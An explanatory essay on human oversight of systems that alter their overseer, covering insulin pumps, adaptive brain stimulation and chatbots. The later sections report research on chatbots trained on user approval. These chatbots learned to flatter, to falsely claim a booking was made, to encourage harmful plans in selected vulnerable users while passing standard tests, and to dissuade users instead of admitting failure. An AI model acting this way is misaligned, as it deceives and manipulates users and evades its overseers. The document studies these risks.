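# Who monitors the monitor: human oversight of AI systems that act on a person's body or mind

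## Why it is hard to oversee a system that can change its overseer

Human oversight means having a person, the overseer, watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals and AI companies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. The usual assumption is that the system does not change the overseer. That assumption fails for insulin pumps, which alter the wearer's blood chemistry, for brain implants, which send current into the brain, and for chatbots, which can shift what users believe and want. The overseer of such a system is often the person it acts on.

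In adaptive deep brain stimulation (adaptive DBS), an implant delivers current through electrodes deep in the brain and adjusts its strength using a brain signal that it records. A blogger with Parkinson's disease who writes as Benjamin describes his experience with the treatment in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For some weeks, his device often failed to pick up a strong enough signal and kept dropping to its lowest setting, which suited sleep but not a working day. His speech slurred, he shuffled and froze more when walking, and he had a few falls. He noticed these problems but could not correct them, because he could not make small adjustments in the adaptive mode as he could in the older, continuous mode. Every change required a clinic appointment, and he eventually went back to continuous stimulation. However, participants in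 a clinical trial preferred the adaptive mode, according to Levinson in *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology*.

In the other case, a person asks a chatbot, most days, whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship, and acts on the answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 23 of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions about once a day or more, though these volunteers were frequent chatbot users and do not represent the public. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts such requests by what the user hands over: the reading of a situation, a moral verdict, a decision, or the wording of a message. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, the share of these requests rose between 2023 and 2026. Usually nobody else sees the answer before the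 user acts on it.

### The loop, and three ways it reaches a person

An automated insulin pump is the clearest example of the mechanism. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, the pump raises or lowers the background dose, and the sensor measures the result. A system that runs this sense-decide-act loop without waiting for a human command is a closed-loop system. Most pumps close the loop only partly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes pumps that adjust the background dose by themselves, often while the wearer sleeps, but depend on the wearer to enter meals.

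A chatbot fits the pattern more loosely, since it normally waits for a message. Within a conversation, though, the cycle is similar. The user's message is the measurement, the chatbot's reply is the action, and that reply affects the user's next message.

These systems affect the overseer in different ways. The pump acts on the body, and affects the mind only through blood glucose. A stimulator acts directly on the brain. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) turn brain activity into commands for a machine, and some also stimulate the brain. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes how developers are now adding AI layers that complete or smooth a partly decoded intention. This may improve the movement while making it harder to tell how much of it the user controlled. A chatbot has no physical contact with its user and works through reasons, tone and suggestion. The user can at least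 reread the conversation, whereas a patient has nothing similar to review after a pulse of current.

Several such systems are in ordinary use at the end of 2026. People with type 1 diabetes use automated insulin delivery every day. Adaptive deep brain stimulation reached European patients in January 2025, essentially as a software update to implants they already had, according to Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic begins rolling out adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's after EU approval*. US approval followed within weeks, and Canada has since licensed the system too (Medtronic, 2026). The manufacturer, Medtronic (2025), said more than 40,000 people had a compatible implant, though not all of them necessarily use the adaptive mode. Chatbots have far more users. Cheng and colleagues cite more than a billion monthly users of conversational AI, and in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*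 (2026), 24% of US adults reported using chatbots daily and 10% reported using them for emotional support or advice.

### The user as overseer

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention that aims to reduce risk sufficiently, and consider it effective to the extent that harms become less likely or less severe. They model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then monitors again. When the overseer is a pump wearer, this outer loop and the pump's inner loop both run through the wearer's body.

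Researchers disagree about whether such a person counts as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may hold at the same time, and in their example of insulin delivery the patient is the main real-time overseer. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that patients who use a mental health chatbot are not oversight personnel. They also note that the AI Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight.

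There is a good argument for the narrower view. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight needs explicit assignment and training, and someone who simply opens a chatbot has had neither. But the system's output still needs checking when nobody has been assigned to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbot companies warn of mistakes and advise users to check important information. In practice, much of the checking falls to users, whether or not they formally count as overseers.

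### Four conditions, and how each can weaken

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective. In their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

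**Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Benjamin's only real option was to abandon the adaptive mode, and he lacked the finer control he needed. Pump wearers have more options. They can override a dose, change a temporary target or turn the automation off, but only while awake. Anyone can easily stop a chatbot by closing the window, but that does not undo a belief the user has already formed or recall a message the user has already sent.

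**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and tell which action would reduce it. A pump wearer gets this knowledge from the display and from physical signs such as shakiness or sweating, and a mismatch between the two is a warning. Gaube and colleagues note that automation may mask those symptoms or make the wearer less vigilant. Benjamin's trouble was visible in his gait and speech. A slow change in mood or confidence would be harder to catch, because he would have to judge it with the same faculty that had changed.

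Conversation can weaken epistemic access in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues also collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chatbot histories, and found that these people underestimated how often they handed their judgement over to the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This is a measure of risk, since the researchers could seldom see what users went on to believe or do. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average, so user approval is a poor way to detect this kind of fault.

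**Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues say a person can lose it through severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances or an active seizure. An insulin pump that delivers too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness, so the fault disables the person who was supposed to correct it. That person loses causal power and epistemic access at the same time, because both often depend on self-control.

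The effects of conversation are less abrupt, but Sharma and colleagues found users who asked the chatbot for permission to make basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. They add that deference is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when it leads to false beliefs or to actions that conflict with the person's own values.

An overseer with **fitting intentions** wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight. Conflicting roles can undermine these intentions even if the system does nothing to influence the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both correct a system's unfairness and invite only the candidates who look best. Patients and chatbot users have a similar conflict, because they want relief or an answer and watching the system is extra work.

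A system may also change a person's intention directly. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but an AI pushes them in conversation, without their noticing, to put economic needs first. They could still object, but they no longer want to. Present adaptive implants for Parkinson's disease target movement, and Benjamin's account gives no sign that his judgement changed. In a study of five patients, a team at the University of California, San Francisco also targeted movement, timing stimulation to each step of a patient's walk, but its senior researcher, Doris Wang, foresees therapies that respond to mood and cognition (HealthDay, *Personalized Brain Implant Provides Step-By-Step Walking Boost For Parkinson's Patients*, 2026).

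These examples may make the influence of conversation on people seem more certain than it is. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites Landes and colleagues, who found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic (given to flattery and agreement) than the human adviser, yet donations did not differ across the groups. Evidently, people can trust an adviser more without being more influenced by it, at least in a single decision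 about money.

### The radiologist's easier position

A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan is in a much better position than an overseer whose own brain the system can alter. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the tool marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, while the radiologist has the scan itself, the patient's history and the authority to override the tool. The tool does not act directly on the radiologist's brain, so its errors do not make the radiologist drowsy. A colleague who has never seen the tool's output can also read the same scan.

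But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, weakens this check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On the wrong ones, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice and may not apply to a working hospital.

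People can also follow an AI's wrong advice after recognising the right answer themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another simulation, trainee doctors classified breast images alongside AI risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

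Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that checking requires. Their work is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents is early, but the concern dates back at least to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. If they are right, ordinary oversight also changes the overseer, though it does so through habit and more slowly than a system that acts on the person's body or mind.

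As a remedy, Sterz and colleagues mention having the radiologist reach a judgement before seeing the machine's output. A chatbot user could do the same by writing down a view before asking. But a patient whose stimulator runs all day can't form a judgement without the device's influence unless someone turns it off.

### Who checks the added monitor

The natural response is to add another monitor, meaning a person, program or institution that checks the system's behaviour. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who watch in real time, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce the rules. For an insulin pump, this means the wearer, supported by alarms, clinicians who review the data about every three months, engineers at the manufacturer, and a regulator.

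The alarm may go silent because of a flat battery, and the clinician's review may rely on records that leave out exercise or illness, so both need checking. If the wearer checks the alarm, the check relies on the person whose judgement was in doubt. If somebody else does, that person needs checking too. The chain of monitors must therefore go on without end, return to the affected person, or stop at a monitor that nobody checks. Handing the task to a second AI does not solve this, because the second AI also needs checking.

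Gaube and colleagues list the monitoring of oversight itself among the open problems, and warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. Extra monitors can still reduce risk, but how much depends on whether they fail for the same reasons as the system they watch. For example, an alarm on an insulin pump adds very little protection if it relies on the pump's own faulty glucose sensor.

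## How a closed-loop implant decides, and what the patient can see

Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers the same current all day, but the needs of a patient with Parkinson's change with every dose of levodopa, the main drug for the disease. When a dose wears off, a fixed current may be too weak and leave the patient stiff and slow. The same current may be too strong when the dose peaks, adding to involuntary movements (dyskinesia). Adaptive stimulation raises and lowers the current to follow these changes.

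### One cycle of the loop

The electrode that delivers the current also records the electrical activity of the neurons around it. In Parkinson's disease, rhythms in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 Hz (cycles per second), tend to be stronger when the patient is stiff and slow. Medication and stimulation both weaken these rhythms, so their strength, or power, serves as the biomarker. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medtronic's Percept implant measures it. The implant samples the signal 250 times a second, separates it into frequencies and adds up the power in a 5 Hz band around a peak the clinician chose from that patient's recordings. The peak may be as low as 8 Hz, below the beta band.

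The implant then compares the power with one threshold or two. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the rule for the dual-threshold mode in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025):

- Above the upper threshold, the current rises.
- Below the lower threshold, the current falls.
- Between the thresholds, the current stays where it is.
- The current never leaves the limits that the clinician has set for that patient.

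The current changes only after the power has stayed beyond a threshold for a set time, which was 1.2 to 2 seconds in the trial that Stanslaski and colleagues describe. The current then changes gradually, by default taking 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a clinician sets the thresholds at 400 and 700 units of beta power and the current limits at 1.8 and 2.4 milliamperes (mA). Suppose also that the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise from the lower limit to the upper and 5 minutes to fall back, so it rises by 0.24 mA a minute and falls by 0.12. At first the power is 550 and the current holds at 2.0 mA. The patient's last dose wears off, the power climbs to 820, and the current starts to rise. A minute later the current has reached 2.24 mA and the power has dropped to 650, so the current holds again. When the next dose takes effect, the power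 sinks to 300 and the current falls to 1.88 mA over three minutes. After another 40 seconds it reaches 1.8 mA and stops there, however low the power goes.

Stimulation weakens the rhythm that the implant measures, so each new recording partly reflects the implant's own last action. The single-threshold mode works on the same principle but much faster. The current rises toward its upper limit whenever the rhythm's power is above the threshold and falls toward its lower limit whenever the power is below it. Moving from one limit to the other takes a quarter of a second.

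The clinician finds the limits by examining the patient. In the trial, the upper limit was the highest safe current that controlled symptoms while the patient was off medication, and the lower limit was the lowest current that still controlled them on medication. To set the two thresholds, the clinician held the current at each limit for 30 seconds and recorded the average signal power. The thresholds therefore mark the range of signal power that stimulation itself could produce in that patient on that day.

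In practice the current moves very little. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), the lower and upper limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 mA, in patients whose fixed current had averaged 2.04 mA. But the FDA lists a far wider range, 0 to 25.5 mA for either limit, so how well the limits protect a patient depends on how well the clinician chooses them.

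### Who can see what, and when

Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, in *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who makes every change to the stimulation, from a human "on the loop", who sets the rules and checks on the automation from time to time. Adaptive stimulation puts the clinician on the loop. Marks and colleagues insist that the clinical team keeps all of its responsibility, even though it may intervene less often. The patient, the clinician and the manufacturer have quite different views of the same device:

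| | Can see | Can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own symptoms; whether stimulation is on; battery level; the handset's screens for the adaptive mode | On or off; pausing the adaptive mode; other settings only within options the clinician allows | At any time, with the handset |
| Clinician | Live beta power and current; ten-minute averages for up to 60 days; events the patient has logged | Frequency band, mode, thresholds, limits, delays | Mostly at clinic visits |
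| Manufacturer | Trial data; faults that clinics and patients report | The algorithm, its default settings and their permitted ranges | During design and at software releases |

The patient's most useful control is the ability to pause the adaptive mode. According to the FDA, pausing returns stimulation to a fixed level that the clinician programmed earlier, rather than turning it off. A patient who feels that something is wrong can therefore return to a familiar state without knowing the cause. Participants in the trial had standing instructions to pause whenever the adaptive mode seemed to work badly, and then to tell the clinician.

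Patients can also add to the record that the clinician reads. The handset keeps a diary of events such as taking medication, which the doctor sees at the next appointment, according to Medtronic's *How to use your patient programmer*. The patient can also trigger a 30-second recording of brain activity, for example during an episode of dyskinesia. These additions help because the clinician's own long-term record uses ten-minute averages, and in the single-threshold mode the current can swing between its limits many times in that period.

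The manufacturer's influence is the least visible to the patient. Medtronic built the adaptive software into its Percept implants but left it disabled until regulators in each region approved it. Japanese patients could use the feature from May 2020, almost five years before Americans with the same model. So an implant can gain the ability to adjust itself years after the operation. Access control is a separate question, covering who may authorise such changes and how to secure the settings against outsiders.

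### What the trials found

Busch and colleagues followed eight patients in Berlin who already had continuous stimulation. The patients answered short questionnaires at home during about two weeks each of continuous and adaptive stimulation, and they knew which mode was running. Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points on the adaptive mode, a statistically significant increase, while the improvement in general movement narrowly missed significance. Tremor and dyskinesia did not change on average, but dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients. Six of the eight chose to stay on the adaptive mode. One gave up before the programming was finished because the likely benefit did not seem worth the extra visits, and another went back to continuous stimulation because of persistent walking problems.

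The largest trial so far is ADAPT-PD, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (*JAMA Neurology*, 2025). It enrolled 68 people who were stable on continuous stimulation. After a set-up period, 45 entered the main evaluation, and 30 of these tried both adaptive modes for about a month each, in random order and without knowing which was which. But they knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations could have affected that comparison.

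Participants kept diaries of their good "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. A participant counted as a success if they lost less than two hours of this time a day in the adaptive mode compared with continuous stimulation. In the dual-threshold mode 91% succeeded, and in the single-threshold mode 79% did; the trial's goal was 50%. The researchers chose the two-hour margin after the fact, and the measure shows only whether adaptive stimulation is much worse than continuous stimulation. Medtronic reports average gains of 1.3 hours a day with two thresholds and 0.6 hours with one in its overview, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, but says it cannot conclude that the adaptive mode is superior.

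Individual results vary widely around the average. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a critical review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that 22 participants did better with two thresholds than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. With one threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse.

Side effects were common while clinicians were still adjusting the settings. HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* reports 60 stimulation-related adverse events in that phase. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia that did not much affect the patient's daily life. Medtronic's overview shows that most of the 60 were a worsening of Parkinson's symptoms or of dyskinesia. During the main evaluation, 13 of the 45 participants had 17 further events, none of them serious, and no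 serious device-related event occurred in the following ten months. These figures are reassuring, though Koeglsperger and colleagues object that the trial had no parallel group on continuous stimulation for comparison.

At the end, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on an adaptive mode. That figure leaves out the 23 people who had dropped out before the evaluation, some because they had no usable signal and a few because they could not tolerate either mode. Koeglsperger and colleagues also point out that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer hours of good "on" time with it. They suggest that patients may value things a diary misses, such as steadier days or a feeling of confidence. Participants also knew they had the new treatment, and their enthusiasm for it could explain some of the preference. A patient's satisfaction can conflict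 with the patient's own record of symptoms, and an overseer who collects only one of them will miss the conflict.

### How the loop goes wrong

Some patients have no usable signal. Stanslaski and colleagues found a strong enough signal in 84% of enrolled patients, but warn that the true share may be lower because some doctors had screened patients beforehand. Even a clear signal is only a partial guide to symptoms. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, beta activity explains about 17% to 20% of the variation between patients in the severity of movement symptoms. This does not show how well the signal tracks one person's symptoms through the day. They add that beta activity reflects slowness and stiffness better than tremor, and has only a weak and inconsistent relationship with mood, sleep and thinking.

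Badly set thresholds are a more ordinary problem. Busch and colleagues treated 16 brain hemispheres, and at the first follow-up visit the current in six of them was stuck at one of its limits. In one patient, the current on the right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until clinicians raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 units to 250 and 500. In another, thresholds based on a short recording made in the clinic were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at its minimum and the patient's symptoms came back. Thresholds that suit a patient one week may also fail the next because beta power can drift, as it did over several days in three hemispheres. Patients needed between 4 and 13 programming visits, nearly eight on average.

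The implant can also mistake electrical noise for brain activity. Walking and heartbeats both produce such artefacts. In one of the Berlin patients, beta power rose during walking, and a test in the clinic showed that most of the increase was artefact. The clinicians dealt with this by controlling both sides from the less affected hemisphere, lowering the upper limit and making the implant wait 3.6 seconds before reacting. Dyskinesia is more troubling, because the involuntary movement may register as high beta power, which makes the current rise, which can make the dyskinesia worse, although limits on the current cap how far this can go. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the safeguards in present devices, mainly these limits, smoothing of the signal and short waiting periods, too weak against noise from movement.

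Even a loop that works exactly as programmed can leave the patient unwell. Busch and colleagues describe a patient whose current on the left side followed the beta signal correctly, between 2.2 and 2.7 mA, while episodes of slowness continued. Events logged on the timeline showed that tremor returned when the current was at its lower limit, so the clinicians raised that limit to 2.4 mA. The same patient eventually went back to continuous stimulation. Questionnaires had shown better well-being and movement on the adaptive mode, but the walking problem, including bouts of short, hurried steps, had not improved. A different control signal may suit such patients better. Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, report better walking with stimulation that depends on what the patient is doing.

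Marks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of biomarker. Some follow the clinical outcome itself and last after stimulation stops. Others show only that the treatment has had its immediate effect on the nervous system, or that a certain amount of energy has reached the tissue. A controller can keep either of the last two kinds on target all day without making the patient any better.

### A measurement that does not pass through the system

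A clinician who reviews the implant's stored recordings is checking the device with data from its own sensor. The recordings can reveal a current stuck at its limit, but they also contain any noise the electrode picks up. To find out whether the loop is helping, someone has to measure the patient independently of the implant.

Wearers of automated insulin delivery systems can easily check the sensor's reading. The sensor sits under the skin and estimates glucose from the fluid there. A wearer who doubts the reading can prick a finger and test a drop of blood on a separate meter. The meter can also be wrong, but a dislodged sensor does not affect it, and a clear disagreement between the two readings shows that at least one is wrong. If low glucose has left the wearer confused, a relative can do the test and read the result. There is usually some time for this because, as Marks and colleagues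 note, drugs act more slowly than electrical stimulation.

Parkinson's disease has no equivalent of the blood test, but other people can see movement and instruments can measure it. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed one man who spent four weeks on adaptive stimulation and four on continuous stimulation without knowing which he was receiving. Every afternoon he was to press two levers with alternate fingers for 30 seconds, as fast and as regularly as he could. Only the left side of his brain, which mainly controls the right hand, received adaptive stimulation. His right hand scored an average of 81 in the adaptive weeks and 76 in the continuous weeks, when its score slowly declined. His left hand's score did not change. A standard examination at the end of each period found no real difference between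 the modes. One patient can't show that adaptive stimulation works better, but the method is promising because it is cheap, takes a minute a day, and can contradict the implant's own measurements.

Mood is much harder. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) classes closed-loop brain stimulation for depression as exploratory. The only evidence it lists is one patient, whose implant responded to fast rhythms in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and who had a rapid and lasting remission. Clinicians usually check such a result with questionnaires and interviews, which depend heavily on the patient's own account. The patient's mood affects that account, and mood is what the treatment is meant to change. Sleep records, activity and relatives' observations provide some outside evidence, but none of them can establish what the person's mood ought to be.

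*Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) includes an interviewed researcher's example of an implant that treats a certain signal as a sign of hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood. Suppose the patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The implant classifies the patient's joy as hypomania and adjusts the stimulation, and the depression returns. The opposite error is also possible, since too much stimulation can bring on hypomania or mania. The patient might attribute either change to the weekend. In depression, the benefits of stimulation can take weeks or months to appear, which makes it even harder to connect a change in mood with a change in stimulation.

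Clinicians who set up such a loop should therefore decide in advance which measurement from outside the implant they will trust, how often to take it, and who besides the patient will review it. For Parkinson's disease, a daily movement test and a relative's observations could provide this check between visits. No outside measure of mood is as good, so clinicians have reason to keep the device's limits narrow, schedule frequent visits, and wait longer before letting it run unattended.

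### Control that the patient does not feel

Patients often do not feel changes in the current, partly because clinicians choose settings that make them hard to notice. Cui and colleagues had the current rise by 0.05 mA a second and fall at half that rate so that the changes would not cause dizziness or tingling. This keeps patients comfortable but removes a cue that the implant has acted.

*Ethical challenges of adaptive deep brain stimulation* (2026) calls this "automatic unperceived operation" and sorts the resulting problems by the source of control and whether the patient perceives it. Unperceived control by an outsider, such as a hacker, could amount to manipulation. When the system itself exerts unperceived control, patients may take the implant's effects for their own doing, making it unclear who they are apart from the device and who is responsible for what they do. When patients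 do perceive the outside control, they may come to depend on it and lose some of their capacity for self-control. The analysis is conceptual and does not show how often these problems occur.

An adjustment the patient doesn't feel matters more when its effect seems like an ordinary change in mood or motivation than when the effect is obvious, like the slurred speech of Benjamin, the blogger with an adaptive implant.

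Some of the people who build these systems share the concern. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive stimulation trials. Of the 23, 65% raised concerns about the automation and its programming, including whether the biomarkers were valid, and 57% about the patient's autonomy and control over stimulation. One doubted whether consenting once is enough for a treatment that keeps changing. Another suggested that the implant might alert patients before making an adjustment, so that they could refuse it. One, however, thought it wise to let patients switch a device on or off but not adjust it, in case they misused stimulation of the brain's reward system.

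Patients may want less control than these researchers want to preserve for them. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. Over that time they came to want less control over the stimulator and to feel more in control of their lives, and neither change was related to how much their movement had improved. The study concerned deep brain stimulation generally, so it provides little evidence about automatic adjustment. But Levinson quotes a participant in ADAPT-PD who described a similar relief at no longer thinking about the disease every minute of the day.

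That relief is a benefit of the treatment, but it also means the patient pays less attention to the device. An alert before every adjustment would undo the benefit, since the current may change many times a day. A better compromise might be an alert only when the current has stayed at one of its limits for several waking hours. (A low current is normal at night because beta power falls during sleep.) Such an alert would be rare in a well-adjusted implant, and it could have flagged both Benjamin's fault and the six stuck hemispheres in Berlin before the next appointment.

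## How a system trained on a person's approval comes to change that person

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which creates a feedback loop between the system and its users. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual method. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, people rate or compare its answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgements. Further training then adjusts the language model to raise these predicted scores, which serve as its reward. Companies now also use synthetic data based on written principles, but human feedback remains central. Some of it can come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

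A chatbot can get better ratings by serving its users better or by changing what they approve of. Training depends only on the ratings, so it reinforces whichever behaviour raises them more, even if nobody intended the chatbot to change anyone.

### A reward that the system can alter

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase its score under a fixed reward rule R(s, a, s′), where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and s′ is the state that follows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a term θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an outcome. The score becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same person may score the same outcome differently at different times. The system's action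 helps determine the next θ as well as the next state of the world.

The total score for a conversation then depends on which θ does the scoring. Two obvious choices are:

- **Real-time reward**, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step: R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + …
- **Initial reward**, which scores every step by the preferences the person started with: R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + …

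If θ never changes, the two totals are equal. If the system can change θ, it can earn more real-time reward by moving the person towards preferences that produce higher scores. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second set yields a higher average score in the long run, every optimal strategy over a long enough period changes the person.

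They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks in effect use real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training on human feedback is closer to a third option, final reward, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

### Five rounds of feedback

Suppose a novelist shows a chatbot one chapter at a time and rates each reply out of 10. She always gives a candid reply a 6. She gives a flattering reply a 7 the first time and an 8 after that, because she comes to expect praise. By her original standards, a flattering reply deserved a 3.

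| | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 5, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid replies, her ratings at the time | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Flattering replies, her ratings at the time | 7 | 8 | 39 |
| Candid replies, her original standards | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Flattering replies, her original standards | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Flattery scores 39 on her current ratings and 15 on her original standards, while the alternative scores 30 on both. The developer collects only the current ratings, so training favours flattery.

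The first flattering reply earns 7 rather than 3 because she rates it after the praise has already had some effect. Real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues define it, would score that round by her earlier standards. Flattery would then earn 3 in the first round and 35 in total, which is still more than 30, but it would take three rounds to get ahead (it would trail 11 to 12 after two rounds and lead 19 to 18 after three).

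Training the system to consider only the next reply would work in that version, where flattery would then lose by 3 to 6, but not in the version in the table, where flattery wins from the first round. Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty more generally. A short horizon can rule out influence that is rewarded only later, but it encourages clickbait, which gains attention now and reduces trust later. A longer horizon discourages clickbait but makes slower forms of influence worthwhile.

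### Which preferences should count

In the novelist's case, the original standards seem the right ones to use. The chatbot caused the change, and its score benefited.

However, a rule that always favours the earlier preferences can go badly wrong. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob objects at first and later wants more. Scoring the system by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, under the same rule the system should keep him one and win him back if he begins to doubt. A therapy chatbot that followed this rule could encourage a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because the patient endorsed them at the start.

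In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it. An assistant that maximises initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there to serve an ambition he no longer has.

There is also a case for judging by the person's later preferences, since people often judge better with hindsight. But by that standard, any influence that ends in approval counts as a success, however the system achieved it.

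Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single strategy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. They point out that a different story with the same mathematics can reverse our intuitions. For example, difficult music recommended to someone who asked for easy tunes could produce the same scores as the version in which flattery scores 3 and then 8. The listener dislikes the first piece and comes to love the rest, and most people would call this an education in taste. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the influence was acceptable.

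### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this risk in chatbots with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users and supply the feedback. They retrained the chatbot on what these users liked and disliked, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel booking, advice on risky actions, and politics.

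Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot told users it had made the booking. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence. When users were unsure about a risky action, it left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training. An overseer who looked at average ratings or a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the problem.

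The remedies tested were only partly effective. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

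The researchers scripted the bad feedback, so these experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. The models were also weak by today's standards. Within six months, though, a much larger system went wrong in a similar way.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

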